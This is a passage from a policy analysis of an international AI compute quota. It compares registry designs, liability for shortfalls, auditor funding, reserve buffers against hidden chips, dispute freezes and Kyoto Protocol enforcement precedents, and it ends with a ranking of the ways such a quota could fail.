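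### One ledger and no credits

Linked national registries would let each government keep control of its companies' data, and an attack on one registry would not stop computing everywhere. But a registry that bypassed the common log could accept units that had already been used for a run elsewhere.

A single ledger removes that risk, but whoever runs it could switch it off. If the United States and China each held a full copy, computing could continue from a copy when the main system failed, and neither government could quietly change an entry. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body passes everything it receives to both governments unfiltered. National offices could still deal with companies and check their identities.

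There is also a reasonable case for credits, which could reward states outside the treaty for retiring chips and could reward safety work that a quota doesn't count. Retiring chips is the better candidate, since an inspector can watch a machine destroy a chip. But setting a baseline is difficult. A chip that its owner was about to scrap would earn the same credit as one with five years of use left, so traders would buy up the oldest chips first. Governments can instead use money to buy the chips they want retired and to fund safety research, and these payments don't raise the cap.

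### Who covers a shortfall

Suppose A's companies use 400 units after A has transferred 50 to C. Requiring A, the seller, to make up the 50 units is fair, but it fails if A leaves the treaty. Inspectors could still idle chips in C, the buyer, but C did nothing wrong. Under joint liability the regime could recover the units from either state, and it would probably choose whichever was less able to refuse.

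A fixed order of liability avoids that bargaining. A gives up units first, with a surcharge so that it can't borrow from its next quota without a penalty. At Kyoto's rate of 30%, A would give up 65 units and receive 335 the next year instead of 400. C would owe the original 50, without the surcharge, only if A left the agreement or missed a deadline. The rule would also make units from badly inspected states harder to sell, which is useful.

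### Who appoints and pays the auditors

Letting operators hire their own auditors is cheap, needs no treaty budget, and keeps trade secrets among people the operator trusts, but it led to lenient auditing under Joint Implementation. A rival state's inspectors have good reason to look hard, but they also have reasons to exaggerate and to copy what they see. Scher and colleagues propose using that rivalry by requiring written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site for any training run above 10^22 FLOP.

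International experts are an obvious but partial compromise. Huggins (2015), in *The Desirability of Depoliticization*, finds that Kyoto only partly succeeded in handing compliance to neutral experts independent of governments. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, distinguish setting rules, enforcing them and checking compliance, and argue that a pause would fail without all three. Giving each job to a different body would at least stop the officials who set a quota from certifying that it worked.

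A workable arrangement would assign auditors by lot from a common list and re-audit at random. Each state could strike a few names from the list, but not enough to choose the team. A charge on each unit could fund the audits. At one cent per chip-hour, the world's 20 million known AI chips would raise about $1.8 billion a year if they ran all the time. The draft treaty instead relies on contributions from the states on its governing council, initially the United States and China, so either could leave the inspectors short of money by not paying.

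### How much of the cap to hold back

If measurement can miss some computing, a regulator that issues units for the whole cap should expect total use to exceed it. A compute regulator could hold back some units, much as forest credit programmes keep a buffer:

units issued = (cap − hidden capacity) × (1 − measurement error)

Hidden capacity is the computation unregistered chips could do if they ran all year, since the quota does not limit them. Measurement error is the share of actual compute use at declared sites that meters and audits miss.

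Suppose the three states' chips could together perform 2,000 units of work a year, twice the cap. The table uses the 6% audit error that Larsen and Dean hope for, although a plain count of chip-hours might have a smaller error. For hidden chips, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news summary, reports that the scenario aims to track 98.5% of chips.

| Share of chips outside the registry | Hidden capacity | Units issued | Units held back |
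|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 940 | 60 |
| 1.5% | 30 | 912 | 88 |
| 5% | 100 | 846 | 154 |
| 22% | 440 | 526 | 474 |

The last row uses the share of existing chips that outsiders can't trace to a named owner. Inspectors with legal powers would find many of these chips, so the share is a poor forecast, but it shows how large a reserve an incomplete first inventory would require. Tight caps also require larger reserves. If the chips could perform 10,000 units and the cap stayed at 1,000, missing 1.5% of the chips would leave 799 units to issue.

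The objection to the reserve is that honest states lose computing because others might cheat. Random errors also partly cancel out. If 100 equal sites each had an independent error of 6%, the error in their total would be about 0.6%. Cheating does not cancel out, however, because it always skews the total in the same direction. A reasonable rule would start with a reserve of about 9%, the figure for 1.5% of chips missing, and release some of it each year if inspections found less hidden use than expected. The three states would then begin with 365, 319 and 228 units instead of 400, 350 and 250.

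### Computing while a dispute is open

A state accused of breaking the rules could keep computing until someone proved the case, or stop until it had cleared itself. Making it stop protects the cap but lets a government halt a rival's work by accusing it, while letting it continue protects the innocent but may make the ruling pointless. Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Romania under the Kyoto Protocol* shows that three months passed between the expert report and the final decision in 2011, and more than ten further months before the ruling on letting Romania trade again. The intervals in the database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Lithuania under the Kyoto Protocol* are almost the same.

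Scher and colleagues set much shorter deadlines. An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Even these deadlines may be too long, since 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft's limit on a training run in little more than a day.

A narrower freeze would do less damage than either extreme. If a state filed a complaint with some evidence, the registry would lock the disputed units and the operator would idle the named cluster. The rest of the country's chips would keep running. If the complaint failed, the operator would get its units back with extra time to use them. To discourage delaying tactics, the rules would let each state freeze only a small share of another's computing in a year, and would suspend that right for a while after a baseless complaint.

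### What Kyoto did when states broke the rules

These rules work only if states obey rulings against them. The closest carbon precedent is Kyoto's compliance system, which was strict on paper. According to UNFCCC's *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism*, a state that had emitted too much had 100 days after its final review to buy the missing units. If it still fell short, it had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, submit a plan, and stop selling units. No state could veto a ruling, which needed a three-quarters majority of the enforcement branch's ten members, including majorities of both the industrialised and the developing countries' members.

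The penalties had a weak legal basis. Article 18 of the Kyoto Protocol required an amendment for any procedure with binding consequences, as the UNFCCC explains, but the countries adopted the penalties by an ordinary decision and left the amendment for later.

The UNFCCC lists 12 cases before the Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch, involving 11 countries. Several concerned record-keeping. The branch barred Greece from trading in April 2008 because its system for counting emissions had unresolved problems (Climate Litigation Database, *Non-compliance Procedure of Greece Under The Kyoto Protocol*). Bulgaria lost its right to trade for seven months from June 2010 (Mondaq, *Three Central And Eastern European Countries Suspended From Kyoto Protocol Carbon Trading*, 2011).

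Croatia's case was closer to double issuance. According to Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol*, Croatia added 3.5 million tonnes to its base-year emissions, the figure that determined how much it could emit. Expert reviewers caught the addition, and the branch ruled against Croatia. Croatia appealed, then withdrew the appeal in August 2011, and IISD (2011) reports that it could not use the carbon markets until the branch decided otherwise. This is the best evidence that an international body can police the fourth link, though Croatia was a small country that wanted to trade.

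Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, found that only nine of the 36 countries that took full part emitted more than their limits in 2008 to 2012, and that those nine complied by buying units. Together the 36 countries beat their commitments by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but about 2.2 billion of that was "hot air", surplus that did not come from climate policy. Compliance was cheap because units were plentiful, so the 30% penalty was never seriously tested in that period.

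The Kyoto Protocol could not bind states that stayed out or left. The United States signed but never ratified, and Canada withdrew in 2011, according to the encyclopedia entry *Kyoto Protocol*. The penalty for missing a limit was a deduction from the state's limit for the next period, so it could not be applied to a state that missed its second limit. UN Climate Change's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025) reports that the enforcement branch closed its last case in September 2025, with no third period in place. The Paris Agreement's committee mostly helps countries with late or missing reports.

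### What the treaty drafts would do instead

Suspension worked on states that wanted something only the regime could give them. For a compute quota, that would be advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only countries with certified regulation could import them. The supply of these chips is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear goods under export control, which Belfield says have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. But the United States and its allies control most of the chip supply, so refusing chips would put much less pressure on Washington than on anyone else. It would also not affect chips that a state already had.

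The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further. Its governing council could order extra monitoring, make a state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would need consensus to act, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Kyoto's enforcement branch gave no state such a veto, but the United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified the protocol. A compute treaty without the veto might lose both the United States and China.

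Between the two powers, the draft relies on each side's intelligence services and the threat of force. A state could take Protective Actions on credible evidence, and the council would review them afterwards. The threat might deter cheating, but it would also make a mistaken accusation far more dangerous than anything recorded in carbon markets.

A state would have to give 12 months' notice to leave and, during that time, remove or disable its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government that left in order to compute more would be unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They suggest stronger options, including switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's clusters, and chips that need regular approval from several states to keep working.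 Neither is ready, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals depend on chip metering and enforcement technology that does not yet meet the standard governments would need.

Other plans leave more to negotiation. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which announced *Plan A*, describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A critical post, also titled *AI 2040*, objects that the deal mainly lets each side see what the other is doing, and that what happens next depends on bargaining power.

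### Where a quota would fail first

This ranking assumes that a quota is in force and is meant to limit dangerous capabilities. It puts first the failures that are most likely and hardest to repair.

1. The quota loosens while everyone complies. This needs no cheating, and at the central estimate it happens sixfold every year. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can tighten a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and either power can veto it. Review conferences come every three years, by which time a fixed threshold would be 216 times looser. The draft would also ban research on better algorithms, which inspectors would find harder to verify than a count of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute. That is a better trigger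 than a calendar, but governments would still have to accept the cuts. This failure would drop off the list if the aim were to save electricity.

2. A major power leaves or refuses to be bound. Kyoto could prevent neither. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that an American president can't simply impose such a regime, because companies own the data centres, courts hear property claims and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. This ranks below the loosening because it is visible, so other states would at least know that the limit had gone.

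3. Some chips never enter the registry. Koopmanschap and Barten put hidden sites first, but they were comparing the tasks of verification, not the whole regime. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes a reply that defends the scenario by estimating that a secret project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. At sixfold annual progress, better algorithms would make up that difference in just under two years, if the project could obtain them. Home computers are a smaller worry. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that a state would have to enlist 5 to 10% of the world's computers, which it could not do in secret.

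4. Operators misreport what declared chips do. Ambiguous meter readings would make this common, but inspectors know where to look, so the damage should be smaller than at a hidden site.

5. Work moves to states outside the treaty. Developers would try this early, as they already do to get around export controls. It ranks lower because a non-member can host only the chips it can obtain, and the members would include the countries that make nearly all of them.

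6. Somebody counts a unit twice. A shared log with locked and cancelled units stops most of this cheaply, and the carbon evidence for it is good. If states insisted on separate registries without a common log, this would move up to fourth.

7. Thieves or tax fraudsters exploit the units. Fixed rations remove most of the profit, and neither crime raises total computing. An attack that closed the registry would be more serious.
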